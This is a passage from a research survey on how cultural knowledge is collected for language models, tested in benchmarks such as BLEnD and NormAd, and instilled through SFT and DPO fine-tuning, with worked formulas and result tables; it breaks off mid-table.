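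Each prompt included five examples based on statements written by people, and the researchers ran each prompt five times with high randomness to get varied answers. They began with about 20,000 concepts and 286 cultures. The answers mentioned 10,510 further cultures, which the researchers used as prompts in a second round. Simple rules then removed about 13 percent of the 581,563 statements, including those that were too long or described vague groups such as "some parts of Asia". The researchers clustered the remaining statements, and GPT-3.5 wrote one sentence for each of the 167,396 clusters.

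One finished record, about tipping in Japan, contains the concept, the culture, a sentence explaining that tipping is uncommon there and can seem rude, the similar statements that sentence is based on, and a frequency of 9. It describes the custom more clearly than the CultureBank paragraph does. The frequency counts only how often GPT-3.5 produced the claim, not how many Japanese people agree with it or even how many web pages the model learned it from.

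Crowdworkers rated 300 of MANGO's statements at 1.53 out of 2 for cultural relevance, meaning whether a statement was plausible as cultural knowledge. CANDLE's statements scored 1.42. Agreement between raters was weak, at 0.33 out of 1. About a fifth of the raters reported that they weren't familiar with the cultures in question, and had instructions to search the internet in that case. Language models are good at writing sentences that sound right to someone who doesn't know the subject, so MANGO's rating may be too high.

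### People from the culture

In participatory collection, members of a culture write the material themselves, though projects differ in whom they accept. For *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), which extended an earlier set of questions about everyday life, each new team recruited five people who had spent at least half their lives in the region. *CulturALL* (2026) asks its writers to draw on personal experience to capture unwritten social cues.

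The largest such project is *Global PIQA* (2025), for which more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions in 136 language varieties about everyday life. Its licence forbids training models on the questions. Palm is smaller, but most of it is meant for training, so it is a better comparison with the automatic collections.

Over a year, 44 native Arabic speakers, all co-authors of *Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), wrote 17,411 instructions with answers. These cover all 22 Arab countries and 20 topics, including celebrations, proverbs and food. About 4,200 are in local dialects and the rest are in Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in books and news. The writers followed a 100-page guide and met weekly, and at least two colleagues reviewed every item. Of the items, 13,559 are for training and the rest are for testing.

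### What each source favours

Every one of these collections is uneven, but for different reasons.

| Collection | Covered well | Covered thinly |
|---|---|---|
| CANDLE (places only) | Food: 240,459 sentences | Clothing: 14,170 sentences |
| CultureAtlas (regional customs) | United States: 42,400 sentences | Iran: 100 sentences |
| MANGO | United States: 9,097 statements | Māori culture: 73 statements |
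| Palm | Eleven countries: more than 500 items each | Eleven countries: about 120 items each |

Web text over-represents claims that many sites repeat in English. People write far more about a country's food than about its clothes. CANDLE ranks repeated claims higher, so a claim on a thousand travel pages can outrank one that every resident knows but few write down.

Wikipedia favours topics that have published sources. CultureAtlas has 70 entries for the Hittites and 69 for the Etruscans, both ancient peoples that scholars have written about at length, but only 58 for the Javanese and 38 for the Igbo, who each number in the tens of millions today. CultureAtlas also has no regional pages for Iceland or Jamaica, but Wikipedia covers both in some detail, so the software probably failed to match them. Wikipedia's editors revise pages until everybody can accept them, which tends to obscure the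 disagreements that CultureBank tries to preserve.

A model-generated corpus favours what the model learned most about, and the wording of the prompts biases it further. Because MANGO used prompts that elicited contrasts, 5,788 of its statements treat "Western countries" as one culture.

Participatory data reflect who takes part. Everyone on the Palm team has a university degree, and most have more than one. Seven countries, including Iraq, Libya and Somalia, had no local writer, so people from neighbouring countries wrote their items. Iraq, with more than 40 million people, has around 100 items, while Mauritania, with about 5 million, has over 500. Palm's guide also recommended trustworthy sources, so some Palm items probably share Wikipedia's bias towards published information.

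Some projects draw on people beyond their own writers. One *Global PIQA* group spent a month adapting sentences they heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. *Global PIQA* still describes its examples as snapshots specific to its authors. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of regional customs in India, likewise presents its answers as participants' reports, not as authoritative claims about whole regions.

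Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues at Google (2025) provide the most direct comparison of sources in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*. They collected the names of dishes, garments, festivals, landmarks and other cultural items in 29 countries, starting with Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90 percent of this data, while food and clothing were scarce. They then asked the model Gemini 1.5 Pro for items missing from the Wikidata list, in ten rounds that gave up to 300 items for each country and topic.

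Finally, they asked people in nine countries about food, clothing and festivals. This produced roughly 200 items per topic, including ordinary food and clothing, that a database search and ten rounds of generation had missed. The items are only names, so a model can't learn from them who eats a dish or on what occasion.

The checks in this project were also uneven. Three native annotators reviewed the 30 percent of generated items with the lowest search popularity, where the researchers expected the most made-up content, but nobody checked the other 70 percent. The researchers kept a reviewed item if at least one annotator approved it. This rule protects customs known only in one region, but it can also let in mistakes.

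*CultureScope* (2025) faced a similar trade-off among web sources. Hand-picked cultural websites were reliable but covered few topics, while Google searches covered every topic but returned material that needed more checking.

### Can a generated corpus add knowledge?

A language model can only write down what it learned in training or can infer from it, so it seems to gain nothing new from using its own text later. Nguyen and colleagues tested this while evaluating CANDLE. They gave 500 multiple-choice questions from cultural quizzes to GPT-3, such as which colour to wear at a Hindu funeral. In some runs, they added the two most relevant statements from a collection.

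| Help given to GPT-3 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| Statements GPT-3 had generated | 75.4% |
| Statements from CANDLE | 81.4% |

The statements from the web helped, but there is no sign that GPT-3's own statements did. The drop with GPT-3's statements was eight questions, so it may be due to chance.

In the MANGO experiments, however, GPT-3.5 did benefit from statements it had written itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these improved conversations between people from different cultures. In one scene, an American in Tokyo plans to leave 10,000 yen for an 8,000-yen dinner. GPT-3.5 had his Japanese friend thank him for the generous tip. When the prompt included MANGO's statement about tipping, the friend told him not to leave a tip. Across 100 scenes, raters preferred the replies written with such statements, mainly because they were more specific and more culturally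 sensitive.

The two results are compatible. A model that has learned a fact can already give it in answer to a direct quiz question, so a second copy of the fact helps little. The restaurant scene includes no question about tipping customs, so a reminder makes a difference. A generated corpus therefore mostly helps the model that generated it use knowledge it already has.

MANGO's statements also improved the replies of a Mistral model and of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The experiment can't show whether these models learned something new from the prompt or just needed the same reminder. A weaker model could certainly learn facts from a stronger one this way.

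Generating the same material many times also helps somewhat to identify the more culturally relevant statements. MANGO's 60,000 most frequent statements scored 1.59 for cultural relevance, slightly above the 1.53 for the full collection. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) arranges cultural knowledge generated by models into chains of actions, intentions and consequences. This adds structure that a list of statements lacks, but the facts still come from the model.

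The limits of model-written corpora are clearest where models have little cultural knowledge. *Global PIQA* includes questions about local life and culturally neutral questions translated from English. In Lingala, a language of Central Africa, the best model answered 92 percent of the neutral questions correctly but only 72 percent of the local ones. The local questions had two options and the neutral ones four, so guessing should have made the local set easier. The local sets vary in difficulty between languages, but this gap suggests that the model's command of Lingala was much better than its knowledge of Lingala speakers' daily lives, and that some entries in a corpus it wrote about them would be guesses.

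Writers who used models to draft questions for the project had similar trouble. Two groups reported keeping 14.6 and 22.0 percent of their drafts. Many of the rejected drafts were probably too easy or generic rather than false. A group working in Tamil found the models' drafts consistently inadequate and stopped using them.

A model can help add new knowledge to a corpus when it has access to other sources. *DIWALI* (2025), a collection of 8,817 items from Indian culture, began with a simple prompt to GPT-4o, but the results came from Wikipedia, which covers India's diversity poorly. The researchers then combined the model with web searches, including of official culture and tourism sites for each region, and one of them inspected every item. The new knowledge came from the websites, and the model helped find and organise it.

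A generated statement is also harder to correct. A reader who doubts a CANDLE record can look up the web pages it came from, but MANGO has no source pages, as its creators acknowledge. Participatory projects can run into the same problem without noticing if their writers rely on chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reviews evidence that text written with models is less varied and can suppress underrepresented perspectives, which are a large part of the reason for hiring local writers.

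### What a record costs

Generating MANGO's statements cost $71 and summarising the clusters cost $41, which together comes to about 0.07 cents per finished record. The work took less than five hours. The figures for CANDLE cover only computing time. Preparing the web crawl took two days on 6,000 processor cores, and extracting the records about countries took another 12 hours.

Collecting data from people costs far more. *What's Not on the Plate?* (2025) describes a project that paid participants, mainly rural Indian women who speak endangered languages, 750 rupees (roughly $9) for each traditional recipe. That is about 13,000 times the price of a MANGO record, not including the local coordinators or the app. However, a recipe with pictures or sound contains much more than one sentence, and these recipes may not be written down anywhere else. *Global PIQA* relied on volunteer writers and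 offered them authorship of the paper.

The difference is much smaller if only checked records count as usable. In the MANGO study, three raters checked each statement and each received 30 cents for every five, so checking one statement cost 18 cents, about 270 times as much as generating it. At that rate, checking the whole collection would cost around $30,000, and the raters often wouldn't know the culture. Heavy selection also takes time. At the rates the two *Global PIQA* groups reported, a native speaker reads five to seven drafts for each one worth keeping.

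## How cultural knowledge and values are tested

To see whether a corpus or fine-tuning has helped a model, researchers test it before and after. Some tests use factual questions, such as what Egyptian hosts expect guests to do with the last of the food. Others describe a situation, such as a guest in Egypt clearing his plate, and the model has to judge whether the behavior was acceptable. A third kind uses questions from opinion surveys and compares the model's answers with those of a country's people. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so the claim that a method improves "cultural alignment" means little without the name of the test.

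### Everyday facts

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on everyday knowledge that nearly everyone in a country has but few people write down, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions, including North Korea, West Java and northern Nigeria, wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers dropped questions that made sense in only one place and asked five people from each of the 16 places the remaining 500. This gave 15,000 short-answer questions in English and 12 other languages. Another 37,557 questions are multiple-choice, with answers from other countries as the wrong options.

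A short answer counts as correct if it matches any answer from any of the five people. This lenient rule can reward a model for matching one person's private habit. But on average only about three of the five people gave the most common answer, so accepting only that answer would penalise models for knowing less common customs.

The 16 models in the study averaged 79 percent on questions about the United States in English, 51 percent on Iran in Persian and 12 percent on Ethiopia in Amharic. The models' weak Amharic explains part of the Ethiopian score, because for places whose languages have little text online, models did better in English than in the local language. But language can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, and the questions for both were in Korean.

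For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) set out to write questions that models would get wrong. People described something from their daily lives, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. An AI assistant turned this into a question with four options, and the same people then revised it to make it harder for a model. Five people from the region answered each question, and the researchers kept the 1,696 on which at least four agreed. These cover 45 countries and regions.

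In the easy version of the test, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 89.6 percent on the easy version and 61.5 percent on the hard one. People scored 92.4 percent.

Chiu and colleagues suspect that models guess answers on the easy version, and they have some evidence. A program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name got 40 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. However, the hard version also lowers scores simply because it requires four correct judgments per question. If a model judges 88.6 percent of single statements correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only about 61.5 percent of the time. The people saw the four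 options together, so their score of 92.4 percent isn't a fair comparison for the hard version.

Models did much worse on questions with several right answers, averaging 21 percent compared with 50 percent on questions with one, while people's scores differed by only 6 points. For example, when asked what utensils people in China usually use, a model may mark chopsticks as right and spoons as wrong. Scores for single countries are much less certain because the average region has only 38 questions, which gives a score of 60 percent a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

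These scores come from models that are now several generations old, but newer models have also struggled with some similar tests. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) adapted 232 BLEnD questions for Portugal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 55 percent correctly with its reasoning turned off. The scoring program looked for the exact wording of the correct answer, so it would have missed correct answers that were worded differently. On *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about food that includes images, GPT-5 scored 57 percent and Claude 4.6 scored 56 percent, while random guessing would get 25 percent. When models chose the wrong cuisine, they were no more likely than chance to choose a related one.

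### Judging what someone did

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can apply what they know about manners, using about 2,600 short stories covering 75 countries. The norms come from the etiquette pages of Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website that draws on interviews with members of each community. GPT-4 wrote the stories, in which somebody follows a norm, breaks it, or does something the norm doesn't cover. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal.

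The model has to say whether the behaviour in each story was acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The stories don't name a country, so the researchers can control how much they tell the model. At the easiest level, they give it the rule, which in Michael's case is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance. At the middle level, they give it the country (Egypt) and a general value (appreciation of the host's effort). At the hardest level, they give it only the country.

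Two graduate students who were given the rules correctly judged 95.6 percent of a sample of 480 stories. GPT-4 scored 87.6 percent with the rules, despite the advantage of having written the stories. When given only the country, the best models scored between 51 and 56 percent, which suggested that they could hardly apply what they knew.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test on a corrected version of the data, with two recent commercial models and five small open ones. Three of their models scored as follows:

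| Model | Rule given | Value and country | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 74.5% | 61.9% | 55.7% |

GPT-5.6 probably knows more about the world's manners than a small model from 2023. Singh and colleagues trace the low scores to the stories whose correct answer is "neither". In one, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who turns up. The rule that comes with the story is that guests may compliment food they don't like. This has nothing to do with sharing, so the correct answer is "neither". A model given only the word "Mexico", without the rule, will sensibly answer that sharing was fine, which counts as a mistake.

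The correct answer is "neither" for about 30 percent of the stories, so a model that never gives that answer can score at most 69.5 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of these stories right when it was given only the country. It scored 65.3 percent overall, so it judged about 94 percent of the other stories correctly.

Singh and colleagues recommend scoring separately whether a norm applies and whether the person followed it. When they used only stories where a norm applied and made the models choose between acceptable and unacceptable, Gemini's lead grew, while GPT-5.6 stayed almost level with Mistral. When the models were given only the country, Gemini's average accuracy across acceptable and unacceptable behaviour was 94 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.6 and 76 percent for Mistral.

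The separate scores also revealed a difference between the small models and the two commercial models that a combined score would have hidden. Even when given the rule, the small models were 38 points more likely to answer that it didn't apply when the character had broken it than when the character had followed it. The commercial models didn't confuse whether the rule applied with whether it was followed in this way.

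### Comparing answers with a survey

Questions about values have no correct answer, so researchers compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. The usual source is GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 survey questions that Durmus and colleagues built. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses a processed version with 2,088 questions, 131 countries and 28,763 country-question pairs. The average question therefore has answers from only about 14 countries, so the scores for two countries may depend on largely different questions.

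Durmus and colleagues measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance. Let *pᵢ* be the probability a model gives option *i*, *qᵢ* the share of people who choose it, and *mᵢ* the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

*D* = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*),

and the distance is the square root of *D*. With logarithms to base 2, both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

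One example is the question of whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the economy a probability of 0.0135, while the share of Americans who chose it was 0.412. If democracy accounts for the rest in both cases, its figures are 0.9865 for the model and 0.588 for Americans. The averages are then 0.213 for the economy and 0.787 for democracy. The first sum is 0.267 and the second is 0.145. Half their total is 0.206, and the square root of that is 0.45. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

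| Comparison | Divergence | Distance | 1 minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and Americans | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Model and Turks | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Model and Russians | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Americans and Russians | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The model is closest to the Americans, but the Americans are closer to the Russians than to the model. A ranking of countries by closeness to the model would put the United States first without showing how far apart the two are.

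The similarity scores in the table also depend on the formula. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the initials JS for the divergence, while other papers use JSD for the distance. For the same answers, the model's similarity to Americans would be 0.79 instead of 0.55 if it were calculated as one minus the divergence. Scores from two papers can be compared only if both used the same formula.

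The measure also ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement. A model that always answers "agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" are both at the maximum distance of 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale. By this measure, the first model is one step away and the second is three.

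The distance between a model's answers and those of a country's people does not by itself show whether the model can tell countries apart. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost all of Hofstede's dimensions. Such answers are never very far from those of any country's people. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) therefore measures how far each country's answers are from the average of all countries, first for people and then for the model. The model has understated the differences between countries if its figure is lower than the figure for people, and exaggerated them if it is higher.

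Comparing a model with a simple baseline is also a useful check. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict individual World Values Survey answers from short descriptions of the respondents. GPT-4o was exactly right 52.8 percent of the time, while always giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of country, would have been right 52.6 percent of the time.

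### How far the format changes the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much models' survey answers depend on details that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, sometimes reversing the order of the options and sometimes asking for an option's number instead of its text. Every model's answers changed, often by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so a change of format could matter more than a typical difference between countries.

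The researchers then had the models act as recruiters and choose between cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring the models to give reasons before rating the letters shifted their preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from -1 to 1. Varying the rating scale from four to six points had effects below 0.09. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also shifted some preferences substantially, but people in those roles might reasonably want different things from a letter.

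Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers differed from people's answers about six times as much as countries' answers differed from each other. A prompt that software had optimised on examples reduced this to about twice as much. Part of the gap probably comes from the comparison itself, because a country's average can fall between two options, while a model running without randomness nearly always picks one.

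In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between two countries. Khan and colleagues also found unequal values when they used a four-point scale that forced a preference, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They conclude that the preferences depend heavily on how the question is asked, though the neutral answers may also reflect training to avoid offence. Neither forcing a preference nor allowing a neutral answer can show how the model would act if it had to divide scarce aid between countries.

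The paper allows that survey-style tests may be reliable in narrow cases. It doesn't test how people respond to the same format changes. People's answers also depend on how a questionnaire is designed, so some of the instability may come from questionnaires in general.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. Nguyen and Ahmad found that rerunning and rewording a question produced more variation than there was between models for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, had four small models explain their answers before giving them. When a Mistral model always produced its most likely text, its average squared difference from American answers was 0.188. When the software sampled from the likely continuations, as chatbots normally do, the difference fell to 0.022. The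 first figure is larger than the difference between Germany and Iran (0.069), while the second is within the range between the Western countries in the study (at most 0.024).

Libovický also found that a model's average answers can be close to people's even when its answers don't correlate with each other the way people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to have a stronger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured the correlation between answers to each pair of questions and compared these correlations between populations. The distances between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setting whose average answers were closest to Americans' was 1.62 away from them on this measure, because its answers were much more strongly correlated.

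Some evidence, however, suggests that models' measured values can be robust to changes in the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes research that infers a model's values from many choices between pairs of outcomes. The inferred values remained coherent after translation into seven languages, rewording and changes to the option labels. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models five versions of each prompt and found that questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 percent on average, but decisions in described situations by only 2.5 percent. Described situations may therefore give more consistent results than questionnaires. But *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of test measure different things, citing a study in which the values models expressed corresponded only weakly to what they did in situations where those values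 mattered.

Question format matters most when differences are small. If training brings a model a few hundredths closer to a country's answers, reversing the order of the options might erase that gain, so researchers should repeat the tests from before and after training in several formats. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as many social scientists do, because it is easy to find one format that supports a favoured conclusion.

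### Culture as more than a list of facts

Better wording can't fix a test that leaves out most of what culture is. Zhou and colleagues, who also criticize collections such as CultureBank, argue that tests of isolated facts have this problem. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which treats culture as something people create by interacting. In this view, one person can belong to several cultures at once, and the same words or habits can mean different things with different people.

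One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks in Spanish what Patricia is looking at, and Patricia tells her in English not to bother, because Lupe's Spanish isn't that good. A list of facts might include that many Mexican Americans speak Spanish, but it would not explain that Lupe is using Spanish to assert that she is Mexican, or that Patricia understands this and rejects the claim. Both treat Spanish as a mark of being Mexican, and their quarrel reinforces that idea.

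Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations that researchers reported in 57 papers on culture and language technology. The researchers reported covering too few cultures in 40 percent of the papers, using too narrow a proxy for culture in 37 percent, and having data that couldn't track cultural change in 12 percent.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, which they call localisation. Developers would first decide what a system is for and who will use it, then test whether it behaves well for those people. A recipe app might need to suggest local substitutes for ingredients. For a health chatbot, differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality, and adapting to a patient's presumed culture could amount to stereotyping. A good test would therefore also measure whether the system leaves culture out when it isn't relevant. If a Jordanian user in Amman wants help with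 a thank-you note to a host, the test might check that the note suits their relationship and doesn't explain Jordanian hospitality.

Other researchers have extended the argument. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) proposes treating any task as cultural if doing it well depends on local expectations. Writing a work email is an example, since Koreans often open messages to superiors with a remark about the season or the weather. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) makes a similar case from anthropology, where many scholars long ago stopped describing cultures as lists of traits. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites a study in which models that browsed the web on a user's behalf showed much less cultural awareness than models that only answered questions.

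A few existing tests cover social norms. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) covers how to behave in Bangladeshi social interactions. For *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 social dilemmas in Danish and had models write free-text solutions. The score depends on whether solutions to the same dilemma agree. Agreement was higher for quarrels between neighbours and shared housing than for some other topics.

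Tests like these cost more and are harder to score, because several replies may be good and judges may disagree about which. Factual tests remain useful for the narrower purpose of checking what a model knows. For example, to avoid buying forbidden foods for a Muslim family, an AI system has to know which foods Islam forbids. A high score on BLEnD is evidence that a model has some of the knowledge it needs, but only weak evidence that it will use that knowledge well.

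### When training and test questions overlap

A model can also score too high on a test because it has seen the answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term leakage for anything that lets a model use information it shouldn't have during a test. Contamination is leakage that occurs when the test itself was in the training data. Most cultural tests are public, so they can end up in the next web crawl. For this reason, the Portuguese questions are available only on request.

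Overlap between training and test data is harder to avoid when models are fine-tuned on surveys, because the World Values Survey is the most common source for both.

The most obvious mistake is to train a model on a country's answer to a question and then test it on the same answer, which shows only that the model can memorise. Leaving out the test country is not enough if the model trains on other countries' answers to the same question. Americans and Britons answer most questions alike, so a model that has learned the American answers can score well on Britain without learning anything about it. *Demographic Pluralism* avoids this by putting all countries' answers to a question in the same set, either training or test. Methods that need training data can use 730 questions, and another 1,191 are reserved for testing.

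Even new questions may not be independent of the old ones. People who think divorce is never justifiable will probably say something similar about abortion, and the survey uses the same scale for both, so training on one question helps a model answer the other. This is legitimate generalisation, but it doesn't show that the model has learned about parts of the culture that the survey leaves out.

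The descriptions of respondents can also reveal answers to the test questions. Ziaei trained models on 15 survey questions and tested them on six others, so no test question was used in training. But each description came from the same person's survey responses. One describes a 68-year-old Australian as strongly traditional, generally trusting and deeply Roman Catholic. If "strongly traditional" is based partly on the person's response to a test question, the description contains part of the answer. Real users also rarely provide such a summary of their values.

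A model is better tested on a different survey from the one it was trained on. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trains models on the World Values Survey and includes a test on the Pew questions in GlobalOpinionQA, which come from another organisation and cover other topics. Restricting this test to the Pew questions matters because a model trained on the whole World Values Survey would already have seen about one in seven of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA.

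## Fine-tuning on cultural descriptions and human preferences

For a model to learn from a database of customs, someone must first turn the records into text it can imitate. Fine-tuning on this text adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The text can be descriptions of customs, questions answered with the help of those descriptions, or pairs of answers that people have compared.

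### From a record to a training example

Shi and colleagues trained models on CultureBank in two stages. In the first stage, the models learned to reproduce paragraphs that GPT-3.5 had written from the records, such as the one about tipping in Japan. This stage gave the models descriptions of customs but no practice in advising travellers.

The second stage provides that practice. The example below adapts a situation and question from CultureBank, and the two answers are invented.

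| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A generous American is planning a first trip to Japan |
| Question | How can I thank staff for good service without offending anyone? |
| Answer written without the record | Leave 10 to 15 percent if you were happy with the service |
| Answer written with the record | Don't leave a tip, since the staff may return it. Thank them in words |

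The instructions for generating questions forbade any mention of the custom itself, so a model has to recognise that tipping customs differ and raise the point on its own. For 2,000 questions that the base model had answered badly, the researchers produced good answers by giving a model each question with the matching description. They also told it not to reveal its source. A model trained on these answers therefore learns to state customs confidently, without indicating that the evidence may be only five TikTok comments.

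### The two loss functions

Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss for one example is

*L*(SFT) = −Σₜ log *π*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ₋₁*).

Here *x* is the question, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the wanted answer. The model with its current parameters is *π*, and *π*(*yₜ* | …) is the probability it gives to token *t* after the question and the earlier tokens. Σₜ adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer.

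Suppose the target answer is "Don't tip there", and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is −log(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 2.53. If training raises the probability of "tip" from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.43. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so a model learns a false custom in a training answer as readily as the wording around it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a form of preference tuning. Each example has a question *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*. The loss is

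*L*(DPO) = −log *σ*(*β* [log(*π*(*a*|*x*) / *π*₀(*a*|*x*)) − log(*π*(*b*|*x*) / *π*₀(*b*|*x*))]).

Here *π*₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and *π*(*a*|*x*) is the probability of the whole answer *a*. The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become, and the second does the same for the rejected one. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how close the model stays to the original.

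At the start, both fractions are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer three times as likely and the rejected one a third as likely. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.59, and training keeps pushing the two answers apart. With *β* at 1, the loss would fall to 0.11, and changing the model further could reduce it only slightly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If both advise an American not to tip, the model may learn something about tone or length, but nothing about tipping. The loss can also fall because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred one becomes no more likely.

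### What training on CultureBank achieved

Shi and colleagues used only the TikTok half of CultureBank, with 9,402 records for training and 1,169 for testing. They trained two chat models, Llama-2-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, in two stages, going through the data eight times in each. The first stage always used SFT. In the second, they trained one version of Mixtral with SFT and another with DPO.

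In the main test, a model answered the question paired with each record, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the answer contained the record's information. The researchers also used two tests built by others: the survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA, and CultureNLI, where the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, as judged by Americans and by Indians. All scores are out of 100.

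| Model | CultureBank questions | GlobalOpinionQA | CultureNLI, American labels | CultureNLI, Indian labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5 | 83.6 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, SFT | 64.7 | 85.4 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| Mixtral | 66.9 | 79.5 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Mixtral, SFT | 67.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Mixtral, DPO in stage two | 68.7 | 80.5 | 56.3 | 55.4 |

Training on CultureBank raised scores on its own questions by 0.6 to 2.2 points. GPT-4 scored 66.1 on them, slightly below even Mixtral without this training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the training also helps on the other two tests. That holds for SFT, although Llama's CultureNLI score hardly changed. But the DPO version of Mixtral, which did best on CultureBank's questions, lost 3.6 and 5.4 points on CultureNLI.

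Two people also compared answers from the original Mixtral and its DPO version without knowing which model had written them. They found the DPO version more culturally aware in 36 percent of cases, the original in 15 percent, and the two equally good in 49 percent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments were difficult, partly because the judges didn't belong to the groups in question.

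In one published example, a health-conscious backpacker asks how to enjoy Europe's dairy products safely. GPT-4 gives ten generic tips, such as drinking plenty of water. The trained model's answer, which recommends French cheese shops and Parmigiano Reggiano, is more specific and more pleasant to read. But it also lists Parma ham as a dairy product and states that ageing raw-milk cheese eliminates any harmful bacteria, which isn't always true. GPT-4's scoring wouldn't catch either mistake, because it checks only whether an answer includes the record's information.

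The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary advice, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the cultural content and how much from training to give shorter, more specific answers.

### Preferences from native speakers

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) did include such comparisons. Its dataset has 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, about a third of which concern other cultures. Most of the questions come from existing collections of instructions. CultureBank and three similar resources together supplied only 50 to 61 usable questions for each of the three cultures, so native speakers who had lived abroad wrote several hundred more about manners and everyday life. They looked for ideas by searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock", which probably gives their questions some of CultureBank's bias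 towards surprising customs.

Nine models answered every question, and native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted their culture's expectations. Second raters largely agreed, with scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the researchers left out controversial questions. The main group of raters had only two Chinese, five Japanese and two Arabic speakers, and two people can hardly represent the expectations of 22 Arab countries.

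For DPO, the researchers paired each question's highest-rated answer with its lowest-rated one. For SFT, they used answers written by people. They set aside 150 questions per culture for testing and had GPT-4o score the models' answers from 1 to 10 against a human reference answer. GPT-4o's scores matched native speakers' ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.93. These are the results for the Chinese questions:

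| Model | Before training | SFT on CARE | DPO on general preferences | DPO on CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 5.40 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
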